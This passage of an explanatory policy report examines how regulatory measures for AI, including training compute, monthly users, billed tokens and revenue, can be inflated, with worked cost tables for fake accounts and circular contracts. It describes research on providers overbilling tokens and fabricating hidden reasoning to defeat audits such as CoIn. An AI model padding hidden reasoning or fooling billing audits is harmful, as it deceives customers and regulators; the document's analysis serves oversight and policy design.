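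They accept reasonable estimates because developers can't obtain some figures. A developer that buys answers from a closed model won't know how many operations the seller used, but can estimate the number from the price. This estimate is rough, because if the seller charges twice as much for the same work, the estimate doubles even though the number of operations stays the same.

To keep estimates honest, the researchers want developers to submit an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would describe its purpose, show the calculation, and justify any estimate or exemption. This would also help auditors detect inflation. If a vendor's discarded text made up nine-tenths of a 1.1 × 10^25 total, an auditor could see that from the itemised report, but not from the total alone, and would know where to look. The remaining principles are to update the rules regularly as technology changes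 and to set separate triggers for cost and compute.

### Checking that the operations ran

Engineers and policy researchers have proposed many ways to monitor or control AI chips. The easiest is to use the billing records that cloud companies already keep of which chips a customer rents and for how long. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these records as usable now. But they don't cover companies that own their chips, and nobody adds up one customer's use across several cloud companies.

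Such checks would make it hard to fake operations on the scale of the US threshold. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a company would need about 32,500 H100s running at 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) write in *How to Catch a GPU* that 10,000 such chips use about 10 megawatts, and that satellites can reliably spot facilities of more than 10 megawatts. The run would need a site of roughly 32 megawatts. A company with no such site and no cloud bills could not credibly claim the run.

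Koopmanschap and Barten focus mainly on the reverse problem, hidden chips that could be used to break an international agreement. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The untraced chips matter less for inflation, since a company that wants credit for its operations has a strong incentive to show an auditor the chips.

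A meter on the chip would measure training compute more directly. H100s already contain operation counters, but these are meant for finding faults, and software on the chip can reach them, so someone who controls the machine might alter the reading. Engineers have proposed more secure designs, including a separate processor in a tamper-proof case that monitors everything entering and leaving the AI chip. This processor could also stop two companies from claiming the same operations.

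No working prototype of such a meter existed when *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* appeared in April 2026. The paper cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology, and another four years to get it into enough chips. A regulator that wants to check a training compute total before the end of the decade will probably have to rely on invoices, electricity bills and the developer's own logs.

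### Checking that the operations served training

Even a perfectly accurate meter would count pointless multiplications as operations, so an auditor checking a training total also has to find out what the chips were doing.

Researchers have trained classifiers to recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and the classifiers reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers against people trying to fool them. Power readings alone are weaker evidence because a climate simulation can draw as much electricity as a training run, and researchers haven't published how often the two get confused.

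Auditors could also repeat part of the training. Developers save copies of a model's parameters at intervals during training. An auditor can take one copy, train it on the recorded data, and check whether the result closely matches the next copy. Koopmanschap and Barten list such reruns among the proposals for auditing declared workloads, along with cryptographic proofs that would let a developer show what it ran without revealing its data or methods. With these checks, auditors could detect a declared training run that never happened or that was actually another workload, such as a weather forecast.

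These checks wouldn't expose real training that served no purpose. A developer could repeatedly train a nearly finished model on the same data, keeping each adjustment to the parameters too small to matter. The bills would be real, the classifier would correctly identify the work as training, and the rerun would match. The total might also be legally correct, because the European Commission counts any compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, and California's definition doesn't require training to improve the model. Similarly, an agency could provide a needless therapy visit and bill for it correctly.

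To catch this, an auditor would have to compare the model before and after the suspicious stretch of training. Models usually improve in a fairly predictable way as training compute increases, so a model trained with 10^26 operations that performs like one trained with 10^25 would stand out. That wouldn't prove padding, because training runs also go wrong through bad data or simple mistakes. Internal messages about why the developer kept the run going would be better evidence, as they were in the home health investigation.

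No developer or outsider is widely known to have deliberately inflated a training total. This is only weak evidence that none has, because researchers and regulators have focused on totals that are too low, and a needlessly long training run would look much like an ordinary expensive one.

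## Monthly users: counting people, bots and paid accounts

A user count is easier for outsiders to raise than a model's training compute, which rises only if the developer cooperates. Anyone with an email address can open an account, and anyone with a browser can visit a website. The best-known user threshold is the 45 million in the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which the European Commission first applied to an AI chatbot in August 2026. Paid accounts could determine whether a service within a million or two users of the threshold meets it, but the most popular services are so far above it that fake users make no difference.

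### Who counts as an active recipient

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) counts people who used a service, whether or not they registered. An account opened in March and never used again adds nothing to the count in April. Someone becomes an active recipient of a platform by seeing or hearing something on it, even without clicking, commenting or buying, or by posting something. For a search engine, the person has to enter a query and see results.

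Platforms and search engines must publish their average number of monthly active recipients over the past six months, and update it at least every six months. A service with 40 million active recipients in each of the first three months and 50 million in each of the last three has an average of exactly 45 million, which is enough to meet the threshold. Each person should count once a month, even if they use both a phone and a laptop. Under the law, this applies only "where possible", because a company often can't recognise a visitor who hasn't logged in.

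Companies may leave bots and scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) out of their user counts if they can do so without extra tracking or processing of personal data, but they don't have to. Two services with identical traffic could therefore report different totals.

The Commission can designate a service based on the service's published user figure, further information it requests, or anything else it knows. It can also prescribe a counting method, but *EU deprioritizes setting out key calculation of tech company user numbers* (Brandstätter and Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in February that this had become a lower priority. There was still no official method in November, according to Legal 500's *European General Court Addresses User Calculations Under The Digital Services Act* (2026).

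The extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The Commission ends a designation once the service has stayed below 45 million users for an uninterrupted year, and the duties stop four months after that. So even if someone inflated a single six-month average and then stopped, the service could face about a year of extra duties.

### The designations of August 2026

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission added three services to those it has designated under the DSA. It classed ChatGPT as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. All three had declared at least 45 million monthly users, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Search Engine Journal gives the figures from the companies' disclosures.

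| Service | Declared monthly average in the EU | Margin above 45 million | Margin as a share of the declared figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT search | About 159.1 million | 114.1 million | 72% |
| Reddit | At most 57.2 million | At most 12.2 million | At most 21% |
| Roblox | About 46.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.4% |

ChatGPT would fall below the threshold only if more than seven in ten of the users OpenAI counted were fake, while Roblox would fall below it if about one in 29 were. Meta estimated in early 2025 that about 3% of Facebook's monthly users worldwide were fake accounts. The same share at Roblox would be 1.4 million users, slightly too few to bring it below the threshold.

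There is no sign that Roblox's figure includes bought accounts. But Roblox tells investors that its daily user figure counts accounts and that one person may have several, so a count like this could be too high even if nobody bought accounts. The Commission publishes the companies' figures without endorsing their methods, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Another designated service, the pornography site XNXX, is listed at exactly 45 million users.

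### A service at 44 million

Suppose a chatbot with web search averages 44 million monthly active recipients over six months, and someone wants to raise that average to 45 million. The six monthly counts must add up to 6 million more. A million extra accounts could each log in once a month, or 6 million could log in only in the last month.

The table uses made-up prices of 50 cents to open a fake account and 5 cents for each monthly login or visit.

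| Method | Accounts | Logins or visits | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts active for all six months | 1 million | 6 million | €800,000 |
| Accounts active for the last three months | 2 million | 6 million | €1.3 million |
| Accounts active in the last month only | 6 million | 6 million | €3.3 million |
| Visits to a service that needs no account | None | 6 million | €300,000 |

Starting early is cheaper because the buyer can reuse the same accounts each month. These costs apply only if the company removes none of the accounts. If it removed 90%, the first method would need 10 million accounts and cost €8 million.

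The buyer could instead pay real people to use the chatbot. About one in ten people in the EU would already be using it, so the buyer would need to recruit roughly 1.1 million at random to add a million users. Adverts that send people to the chatbot would also work. The company would have no grounds for excluding these visitors, because they are real people who used the service, but a rival that ran such adverts would be paying to find customers for its competitor.

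A rival also has to know that the service is at 44 million, because buying a million accounts on a service with 30 million users would waste the money. Companies below the threshold often don't say how far below it they are. Pexels, a stock photo site, states only that its monthly average for January to June 2026 was "below 45 million".

A service near the threshold may soon cross it without any fake accounts. The Chinese marketplace Temu opened to EU shoppers in April 2023 and reported about 93.7 million monthly users by October 2024, according to the European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025). It gained an average of about 5 million users a month, so a million fake accounts would have equalled less than a week of growth.

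### Zalando, Stripchat and the burden of proof

A company that thinks its user count is too high has to be able to show it. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, lost a case over this in September 2025 at the General Court, which hears challenges to the Commission's decisions.

Zalando sells its own stock and also lets other retailers sell through its site. Only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. More than 83 million people a month used the site, but Zalando claimed only about 30 million active recipients, based on the other retailers' share of sales. Share of sales was a poor proxy, since a shopper can look at those retailers' products without buying any.

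The court held that people count if they were exposed to information from the other retailers, including a product's name or photograph. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), some products had a single page regardless of who was selling them, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen the other retailers' information from those who hadn't, so the Commission could count all 83 million. RTÉ reported that Zalando said it would appeal.

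The ruling matters for AI assistants because many do more than search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a hybrid service, and OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million is for its search function, so it presumably excludes people who only ask for help with an email. A company that couldn't separate search users from other users might have to count everyone. According to Mondaq, providers of other assistants with web search will study the designation closely.

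A second case shows how hard it can be to remove doubtful users from a count. Stripchat, a pornographic webcam site, reported about 31 million monthly recipients in 2023, after subtracting 49% from its number of unique visitors for people who left after viewing one page. The Commission replied that the unique-visitor figure already excluded most of those people, because it covered only visitors with a minimum number of active daily visits. The Commission used about 62 million and designated the site that December.

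In August 2024 Stripchat's owner recalculated the figure as about 37 million. According to Legal 500, the General Court ruled in October 2026 that the new figure came too late to affect the designation. The court also held that the Commission didn't have to clean the data itself, for instance by working out the effect of VPNs, which can make users appear to be in another country. As of early December, the owner could still appeal.

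The Commission ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025. The site had been subject to the extra duties for about a year by then, and they applied for another four months, even though it had never reached the threshold according to the site's own revised figure.

Neither case involved bought accounts, but the same reasoning would apply to them. A company that found 2 million fake accounts after its designation probably couldn't get the decision annulled because of them. It would do better to find them before it reports and record how it did so, because it gets only ten working days to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings.

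### The supervisory fee

Designated services also pay for their own supervision. The Commission estimates the cost for the coming year and divides it among them. It levied €54.8 million in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission's tasks* (2026). The fee depends partly on user numbers, so it is an existing usage-based charge that can apply to an AI service.

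*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023) gives each service a coefficient based on its monthly recipients. The coefficient is 1 for 45 to 54.9 million recipients and rises by 0.2 for each further 10 million, up to 2 for 95 to 104.9 million. If it kept rising at that rate, ChatGPT's coefficient would be 3.2. A service designated for only part of the year pays proportionately less.

Suppose the total bill is €55 million and all the services' coefficients add up to 80 (a made-up figure). A service with 54 million recipients and a coefficient of 1 would owe about €687,500. If a rival paid for another million accounts, at a cost of €800,000 at the earlier prices, the service's coefficient would rise to 1.2 and it would owe about €135,000 more.

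The rival would get a little of that back, because the total bill is fixed and a higher share for one service means lower shares for the rest. A rival with a coefficient of 1 would save about €1,700.

No company pays more than 0.05% of its group's worldwide profit for the previous year, and the other companies cover any shortfall. A company that made a loss therefore pays nothing, however many users it has. Meta, which is very profitable, expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025).

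For the 2023 fees, the Commission applied one method to count every service's users, with data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It didn't rely on the companies' own figures because the companies had used different methods and some had kept their figures confidential. Meta and TikTok challenged this approach and won in September 2025. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, but found that the law required it to put the details of the method in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament and national governments can block, instead of attaching them to each company's bill.

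The court annulled the fee decisions but left them in effect until the Commission fixed the problem, for up to 12 months after the judgments became final. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, so the 12 months had not started.

The Commission does not appear to have replaced the method yet. In May 2025, *Platforms to see EU Digital Services Act 'supervisory' fee rule change* (Newman, 2025) reported that the Commission would propose a change by the end of June. But the Commission charged the 2025 fees under the same 2023 regulation, and by March 2026 it faced eleven court cases over fees.

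Outside data could also help detect bought accounts. If a service's own figure jumped by 2 million and an independent estimate barely changed, the Commission would have reason to ask why. Traffic estimates are rough, though, so a jump of that size on a service with 45 million users could easily fall within the margin of error.

### User counts in AI laws

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission uses user numbers as a secondary test when deciding whether to designate a model below the compute threshold. Two of the seven criteria it considers, listed in Annex XIII, concern users. One is the number of registered end users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The other is the model's reach, which the Commission presumes to be high if the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU.

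A threshold of 10,000 business users is much easier to reach than one of 45 million users. A model with 9,500 business users needs only 500 more, which would cost €25,000 if small firms would register for €50 each. The annex counts registered businesses rather than active ones and has no rule for dormant accounts.

Even when a model reaches 10,000 users, the Commission must still decide whether its capabilities or impact match those of models above the compute threshold, based on criteria such as its size, training data and test results. For a weak model with 500 sham customers, these criteria should carry more weight than the user count. A developer can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

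South Korea's AI Basic Act counts daily users, whereas an account in the EU needs to be active only once a month to count. Foreign AI companies above certain sizes must appoint a local representative in Korea, and one test is an average of 1 million daily users there over the last three months of the previous year. To raise a service from 950,000 to 1 million, a buyer would have to keep 50,000 accounts active every day for those three months, or 4.6 million account-days.

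California's AI Transparency Act has a looser test. It covers generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly "visitors or users", so a paid visitor might count without opening an account. Among other duties, the company must offer a free tool for detecting content that its system made. A rival seems unlikely to pay much to impose those duties on a company.

### Who might buy the accounts

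A rival might spend €800,000 to burden a competitor that has 44 million users, but the competitor has good reason to resist. A service just below the 45 million threshold would prefer a smaller count and can legally leave out the bots it finds, whereas relay companies and rural telephone companies earned money on the minutes they recorded. But investors and advertisers like to see growth, so a company that had boasted about its new users might find it awkward to tell the Commission that a million of them were fake.

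A marketing contractor might inflate the user count simply to earn fees. If a chatbot company pays an agency €2 for each new user who stays active for six months, the agency could, at the earlier prices, supply a fake user for 80 cents and keep €1.20, or €1.2 million on a million accounts. The agency could do this without knowing about the DSA. The company would be paying to inflate its own count, and could end the scheme by checking the accounts or by paying only for users who buy a subscription.

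AI companies have fake accounts among their users. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models and train their own models on the answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account. Someone inflating a monthly user count would use many more accounts and visit once from each. The 24,000 accounts would supply only 2.4% of the million in the earlier example.

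There seems to be no publicly documented case of anyone buying users to push a service over a legal threshold. In the known disputes, companies have argued that the Commission's method of calculation made their counts too high. This is fairly weak evidence that it has never happened, since a company can report that it is "below 45 million" without saying how many fake accounts it removed, and a successful scheme would look like ordinary growth.

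### When an agent does the visiting

AI agents that browse and shop for people make it harder to say what counts as a user. Suppose a woman asks an agent to find running shoes, and it checks 40 online shops and buys from one. On her own, she might have visited three. If the shops count her agent's visits as hers, she becomes an active recipient of 40 services that month. Millions of people doing the same could raise every shop's count without anyone paying for fake users.

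Only natural and legal persons count as recipients under the DSA, so the agent itself can't be one. It's less clear whether the woman was "exposed" to the 39 shops whose pages only the agent read. In the Zalando case, seeing a product's name or photograph counted as exposure, but the case concerned people who looked at the pages themselves.

A shop's software may count too many or too few monthly users. It can count five agents working for one person as five visitors. If a thousand people use agents that run on the same company's servers, the software can mistake them all for a single bot, and the shop may leave them out of the count.

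Agents also make fake users more convincing. A bot that loads one page and leaves is fairly easy to filter out, but an agent can hold a sensible conversation with a chatbot or compare shoes in an online shop for ten minutes, as a real customer's agent would. The shop would have to find out whether the agent was acting for a customer, and the DSA doesn't require it to track people to do so.

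## Tokens and revenue: counts kept by the seller

AI companies usually charge by the token and count the tokens themselves. A customer can read the report a model writes, but usually can't check how many tokens the model used. A dishonest seller could therefore bill for more tokens than its model produced. If the government taxed tokens, the seller would also have a reason to report fewer to the tax authority than to its customers.

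Revenue is easier to check because both buyer and seller keep records. But a seller can raise its revenue by giving customers the money to buy from it. A revenue threshold may count these sales like any others, although a tax takes a share of them.

### What one token covers

Before a model processes text, software called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The number of tokens in a sentence can change with the model's tokeniser or when the sentence is translated into another language. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) therefore warn in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* that tokens are not a standard unit, although they support a token tax.

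Even a single tokeniser's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text. "Damascus" might be two tokens ("Dam" and "ascus") or four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus"). Both splits fit the main token-tax bill's definition of tokens as discrete units of data.

Many models also generate reasoning before they answer. Providers charge for this reasoning as output but often show the customer only a summary. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example in which a model used 2,624 hidden tokens to produce an answer of a little over 300 tokens. At the hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, the customer would pay about 1.5 cents, including 1.3 cents for the hidden tokens.

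Agents make the count even harder to interpret. If an agent takes 20 steps to check a contract of 50,000 tokens and sends the whole contract to the model at every step, the model receives 1 million tokens. Providers often store text they have just processed and charge less when the customer sends it again. If the normal price is $5 per million tokens and repeated text costs a tenth of that, the bill for the contract is about 73 cents, which would buy 145,000 tokens at full price. Depending on the method, the same contract counts as 50,000, 145,000 or 1 million tokens.

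### Billing for four tokens instead of two

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) give the "Damascus" example in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*. The provider's model generates the two-token version, but the provider bills for the four-token version. The customer receives the same word either way. The provider could also bill for each letter separately, which would quadruple the price.

Competition doesn't necessarily prevent providers from inflating token counts. A provider that charges half its rival's price per token but reports twice as many tokens for the same answer earns the same amount, and its lower advertised price may attract more customers.

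One safeguard would be to make providers disclose the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. Models commonly choose each token from a shortlist of the likeliest candidates. If a token on the bill wasn't on the shortlist, the customer knows the model couldn't have produced it. The researchers proved that finding the split of a text into the most tokens that passes this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

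But a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. The researchers wrote a simple program that repeatedly splits a token in two, then checks whether the model could have produced the resulting sequence. If it couldn't, the provider reports the true count. They tested the program on 600 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare AI models. With a small model from Meta's Llama family, the program overcharged by up to 11.2% when the shortlist covered 99% of the probability. The maximum fell to 1.8% when the shortlist covered 95%, and to 0.28% when it covered 90%, because a shorter list leaves less room for unusual splits.

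The provider has to pay for the computing used to run the check, but the extra revenue exceeded that cost across a wide range of profit margins. The program worked at settings that make a model's word choice more varied, which people sometimes use for creative writing, so the 11.2% is not an estimate of what customers overpay. The experiment shows that a provider could cheat in this way, but not that any provider does.

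The researchers propose charging by the character, since "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider splits it. They prove that if a price is the sum of the prices of individual tokens, only character-based pricing removes the provider's incentive to misreport the split. A provider that charges $5 per million tokens and averages four characters per token would instead charge $1.25 per million characters. Its average profit margin could stay the same, though its profit would vary between answers because its costs would still depend on tokens.

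### Auditing hidden reasoning

Charging by the character protects customers only if they can see the characters. When the reasoning is hidden, a provider can report a false count or have the model write extra text that doesn't improve the answer. The false count is invented volume, while the extra text is closer to induced volume because the model did produce it. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) warns of a similar problem it names call inflation, in which an agent service could charge for more calls to models or tools than a job required.

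*CoIn* (2025) proposes an outside auditor. The provider would turn the hidden tokens into numerical representations and commit to them cryptographically, so that it couldn't change them later without detection. The auditor would use these to count the tokens and test whether the reasoning was relevant to the answer. *Predictive Auditing* instead estimates how much reasoning a question should have needed, and the customer can compare that estimate with the bill.

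*Token Inflation* (2026) found ways to defeat both methods, which rely on evidence that the provider controls. By reusing or fabricating plausible blocks of reasoning, a provider could pass CoIn's checks with token counts inflated by 1,469% on average. At that rate, the 2,624 hidden tokens in the earlier example would become about 41,000, and their cost would rise from 1.3 cents to 21 cents. A provider could also fool the estimate of reasoning length by rewriting its answers or supplying misleading training data.

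Customers can partly protect themselves by comparing the cost of finished jobs. A company that sends the same thousand test questions to two providers every month will notice if one provider's bills double while its answers stay the same. It may not be able to tell whether the provider is cheating or the model has started reasoning at greater length, but it can switch to the other provider either way.

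### H.R. 10044 taxes the higher of two amounts

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act (H.R. 10044) would tax dollar values instead of the raw number of tokens. A company's tax would be

max [2% × M, 3% × (R + P)]

M is the fair market value of the tokens the company processes, R is what it receives for AI services, and P is certain transactions with related parties. According to PRIA, these starting rates apply while unemployment, including people who have given up looking for work, is 5% or less.

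In a *New York Times* interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: The AI Token Tax*, Casar said that taxing the higher of the two calculated amounts would stop companies from gaming the system by changing the definition of a token. But a new definition shouldn't affect the token calculation much, because it uses market value. If a company makes its tokens twice as long and doubles the price of each, their total value stays the same. The revenue calculation is more useful when a company and the tax authority disagree about what the tokens are worth.

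At the starting rates, the token calculation gives the higher tax only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times R + P. A company that sells all its tokens at market price will therefore pay 3% of its revenue, and its token count won't affect its tax. The token calculation matters mainly for companies that give a lot of tokens away.

The table shows two made-up companies, each with $1 billion in AI revenue and no related-party transactions. The first has mostly paying customers and processes $1.2 billion worth of tokens, while the second has many free users and processes $2 billion worth. Each then gives customers $100 million on condition that they spend it on its tokens.

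| Company | 2% of token value | 3% of revenue | Tax due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly paying customers | $24 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| Same company after the extra $100 million | $26 million | $33 million | $33 million |
| Many free users | $40 million | $30 million | $40 million |
| Same company after the extra $100 million | $42 million | $33 million | $42 million |

The first company gets its $100 million back as sales but owes another $3 million in tax. If it spends 40 cents on computing for every dollar of tokens it sells, the scheme costs it $43 million in all. The company with many free users owes another $2 million. These figures assume the tax rules count the extra purchases as ordinary sales. If the rules treated the money as a discount, the first company's taxable revenue wouldn't rise, so the scheme would achieve nothing.

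The tax would do much less to stop a seller from cheating real customers. A seller that bills them $1 million for tokens its model never produced would owe at most $30,000 more in tax at the starting rates and keep at least $970,000.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, says the related-party part covers certain transactions with affiliated companies. Including these makes it harder for a company to reduce its taxable revenue by selling through an affiliate. It also makes circular sales within a group expensive. If two affiliates sold the same $100 million of AI services back and forth five times and every sale counted, they would owe $15 million on services that no outside customer had bought.

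The two available summaries of the bill describe the token calculation differently. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar refers to tokens that companies sell, while PRIA refers to tokens processed. An AI company whose programmers use its models all day processes many tokens it doesn't sell, so the wording could affect its tax.

The tax would also be harder to check for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Casar's office says the company that deploys such a model would pay the tax if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. But a company running a model on its own computers receives no token bill that the tax authority could check, so it would have to report how much it used the model and why.

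### Whether a tax authority could check the count

In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, asks how anyone can identify one token to tax when digital data can be divided and rearranged in endless ways. This is a strong objection to a flat charge on each token, but a weaker one to H.R. 10044, which taxes value. Under that bill, the government would still have to decide what free tokens are worth.

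Irwin and colleagues think audits could make a token tax workable. Cloud companies that run AI models for others would check the reported token counts against their own records. If that failed, the tax authority could charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. As a last resort, auditors could inspect how the model generated its answers. They acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems with the first two methods, so for now auditors would need access to the model itself.

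Cloud records provide an independent check only if the cloud company and the AI company are separate. Google, for example, runs its models in its own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same requirements to a company that is both cloud provider and AI developer, but that company would be auditing itself.

The standard amount is also designed to catch companies that report suspiciously few tokens, so a company that exaggerated its count would pass the test. Irwin and colleagues expect a dishonest company to overcharge its customers and understate its tokens to the government. Comparing the tax return with a sample of customers' bills would expose the discrepancy, but not show which count was correct.

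They would tax only final consumption, so a business that bought tokens to build a chatbot wouldn't pay. That would give sellers a reason to relabel ordinary customers as such businesses, and the tax authority would have to check what customers did with their tokens as well as how many they used. PRIA's summary of H.R. 10044 doesn't mention such an exemption, though it does mention exclusions for some research and nonprofit uses.

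Irwin and colleagues accept that a tax on computing operations might be easier to audit than a tax on tokens. They prefer to tax tokens because an engineer might find a way to generate the same 1,000 tokens with half as many operations, which would halve a tax on operations even though the customer received the same product. But token counts have a similar weakness, because they fall if a model learns to reach the same answer with half as much hidden reasoning, even though the answer is just as valuable to the customer.

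A profits tax would not require counting tokens or operations, but Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. Governments could tax revenue instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that the government could take 3% of the revenue from model use, according to Osmonbekov. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) describes a draft bill from Senator Ron Wyden that would tax gross receipts from data centre services. Neither plan would require a token count, but a company could try to disguise its receipts as income from something else.

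### Staff, publishers and investors

Outside the tax system, people sometimes want a high token count. The clearest documented case from 2026 is Amazon, where staff ran pointless tasks to climb the company's leaderboard. Meta's leaderboard recorded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, which would cost $300 million at $5 per million tokens. If staff used agents that kept sending the same text, as in the contract example, the cost might be closer to $44 million. A ranking based only on tokens can't show how many of them were useful.

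Employers could end these private contests without a regulator. Under H.R. 10044, the companies that sold the tokens would have owed tax on the pointless tasks.

Royalties could give publishers a similar motive. Perplexity, an AI search company, said in 2025 that it would share money with publishers partly according to how often its assistant used their articles. If an AI company paid 1 cent for each answer that used a publisher's article, a publisher that spent $1,000 on bots to get a million such answers through free accounts would make a $9,000 profit. If the royalties came from a fixed pool, other publishers would lose money, as other musicians did in Michael Smith's streaming scheme. The AI company could make this much more expensive by counting only questions from paying subscribers.

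AI companies also use token counts to show investors how fast they are growing. Google said in July 2025 that it was processing more than 980 trillion tokens a month, about twice the figure it had given in May. Such a figure rises when a company attracts more customers, but also when its models reason at greater length or its agents repeatedly read the same documents. Investors can't tell from the total how much of the growth came from each.

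### Public subsidies for computing

Governments also subsidise AI computing. Shanghai and some other Chinese cities offer companies vouchers towards the cost. A subsidy that rises with the amount of computing creates the same temptation as the relay fund's payment per minute. The usual protection is to make the company pay part of the bill, so it has no reason to rent chips it doesn't need.

A secret refund can defeat that protection. Suppose a city reimburses half of what start-ups spend on renting AI chips. A data centre charges a start-up $4 million for a million chip-hours. The start-up pays and gets $2 million back from the city. The data centre then secretly returns $2.5 million, so the start-up gains $500,000 and the data centre keeps $1.5 million, all of it funded by the city's $2 million.

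An auditor could tell from activity records if the chips sat idle, but the start-up could keep them busy with a pointless training job. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, a million chip-hours would use about $100,000 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, leaving most of the city's $2 million to share. The auditor would then see an accurate invoice, a real payment and busy chips. The refund would be the best evidence of fraud, so the auditor would need the data centre's bank records as well as the start-up's.

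A private sponsor that suspected this could refuse to renew the arrangement. A city normally has to follow its published rules until it changes them, but it can also recover the money or ask prosecutors to bring charges. A cap on each company's subsidy would reduce the possible loss, unless the same people could set up several start-ups.

### Circular contracts and the $500 million test

In a circular contract, a company funds another company, which then buys its products. AI companies have made some very large deals like this. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia said they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Such a deal can have an ordinary commercial purpose, since a young company may need both money and computing.

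A frontier developer with annual revenue of $460 million could cross the $500 million legal threshold in California and New York by investing $50 million in start-ups that agree to spend the money on its models. If it can record all $50 million as revenue, it reaches $510 million and becomes a large frontier developer.

If investors valued the company at 20 times its revenue, another $50 million in revenue would raise its value by $1 billion. The company could therefore cross the threshold as a side effect of trying to impress investors. This seems a more plausible reason for inflating a regulatory count than wanting to burden a competitor or to acquire a label that brings extra duties.

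Accounting rules make the scheme harder to carry out. Under American standards, a payment to a customer normally reduces the revenue recorded from that customer, unless the customer provides something separate in return. If the developer gave the start-ups $50 million to spend on its models, it should record little or no extra revenue. An investment is harder to judge because the developer receives shares, and start-up shares rarely have a clear market price. If the developer pays $50 million for shares worth $10 million, the other $40 million looks like a disguised discount.

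Companies have inflated revenue through reciprocal deals before. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission accused the telephone company Qwest of fraudulently recording more than $3.8 billion in revenue to meet its revenue targets. Some of it came from swaps in which Qwest and other carriers bought network capacity from one another. Qwest paid $250 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the allegations.

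Sales between affiliates could also inflate the total if a regulator added up the revenue of each company in a corporate group. If one affiliate paid another $50 million, that sum would count towards the $500 million. Regulators could avoid this by using the group's combined accounts, which normally leave out internal sales.

The timing of a few large orders can also decide whether a developer meets a test based on one year. The federal discussion draft of June 2026 used gross revenue in the previous calendar year, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress Unveils 269-Page Great American AI Act* (2026). A customer that used $50 million of tokens in December instead of January could push a developer over the revenue threshold a year early without buying more than it needed.

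### Why the FRONTIER Act also counts spending

The July text of the FRONTIER Act replaced that test with two conditions, measured over three years. A developer counts as large if it has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending, and as very large if it has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending.

A developer has to meet both conditions, so extra revenue changes its category only if it has already trained a model above the compute threshold. The table shows three hypothetical developers that have done so. Each adds $100 million in revenue through circular contracts.

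| Three-year revenue | Three-year development spending | Category before | Category after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million, rising to $140 million | $1.5 billion | Frontier developer | Large |
| $4.95 billion, rising to $5.05 billion | $12 billion | Large | Very large |
| $2 billion, rising to $2.1 billion | $900 million | Frontier developer | Frontier developer |

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's original cosponsors, said it would focus on the handful of companies building the most powerful models and spare start-ups, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill's supporters don't present the spending test as a defence against inflated revenue, but it serves Franklin's aim better than a revenue test alone, because a company can earn a lot from AI without developing much of it. The bill also requires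 revenue, though, so a developer that spends $10 billion before it has a product to sell would stay out of both upper categories.

Rep. Lori Trahan's bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines development spending as money "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI. The definition doesn't list the cost of answering customers' requests, so paying people to use a chatbot could raise the developer's revenue but wouldn't normally raise its development spending.

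A circular contract can raise spending too. If a cloud company invests $200 million in a developer on condition that the developer spends it on training, the developer's three-year total rises by $200 million. If the training is useful, the higher figure correctly shows that the developer has grown. Overpriced computing is more of a problem. A developer that pays $4 per chip-hour when the market price is $2 reports twice as much spending for the same work, and the definition doesn't mention market prices.

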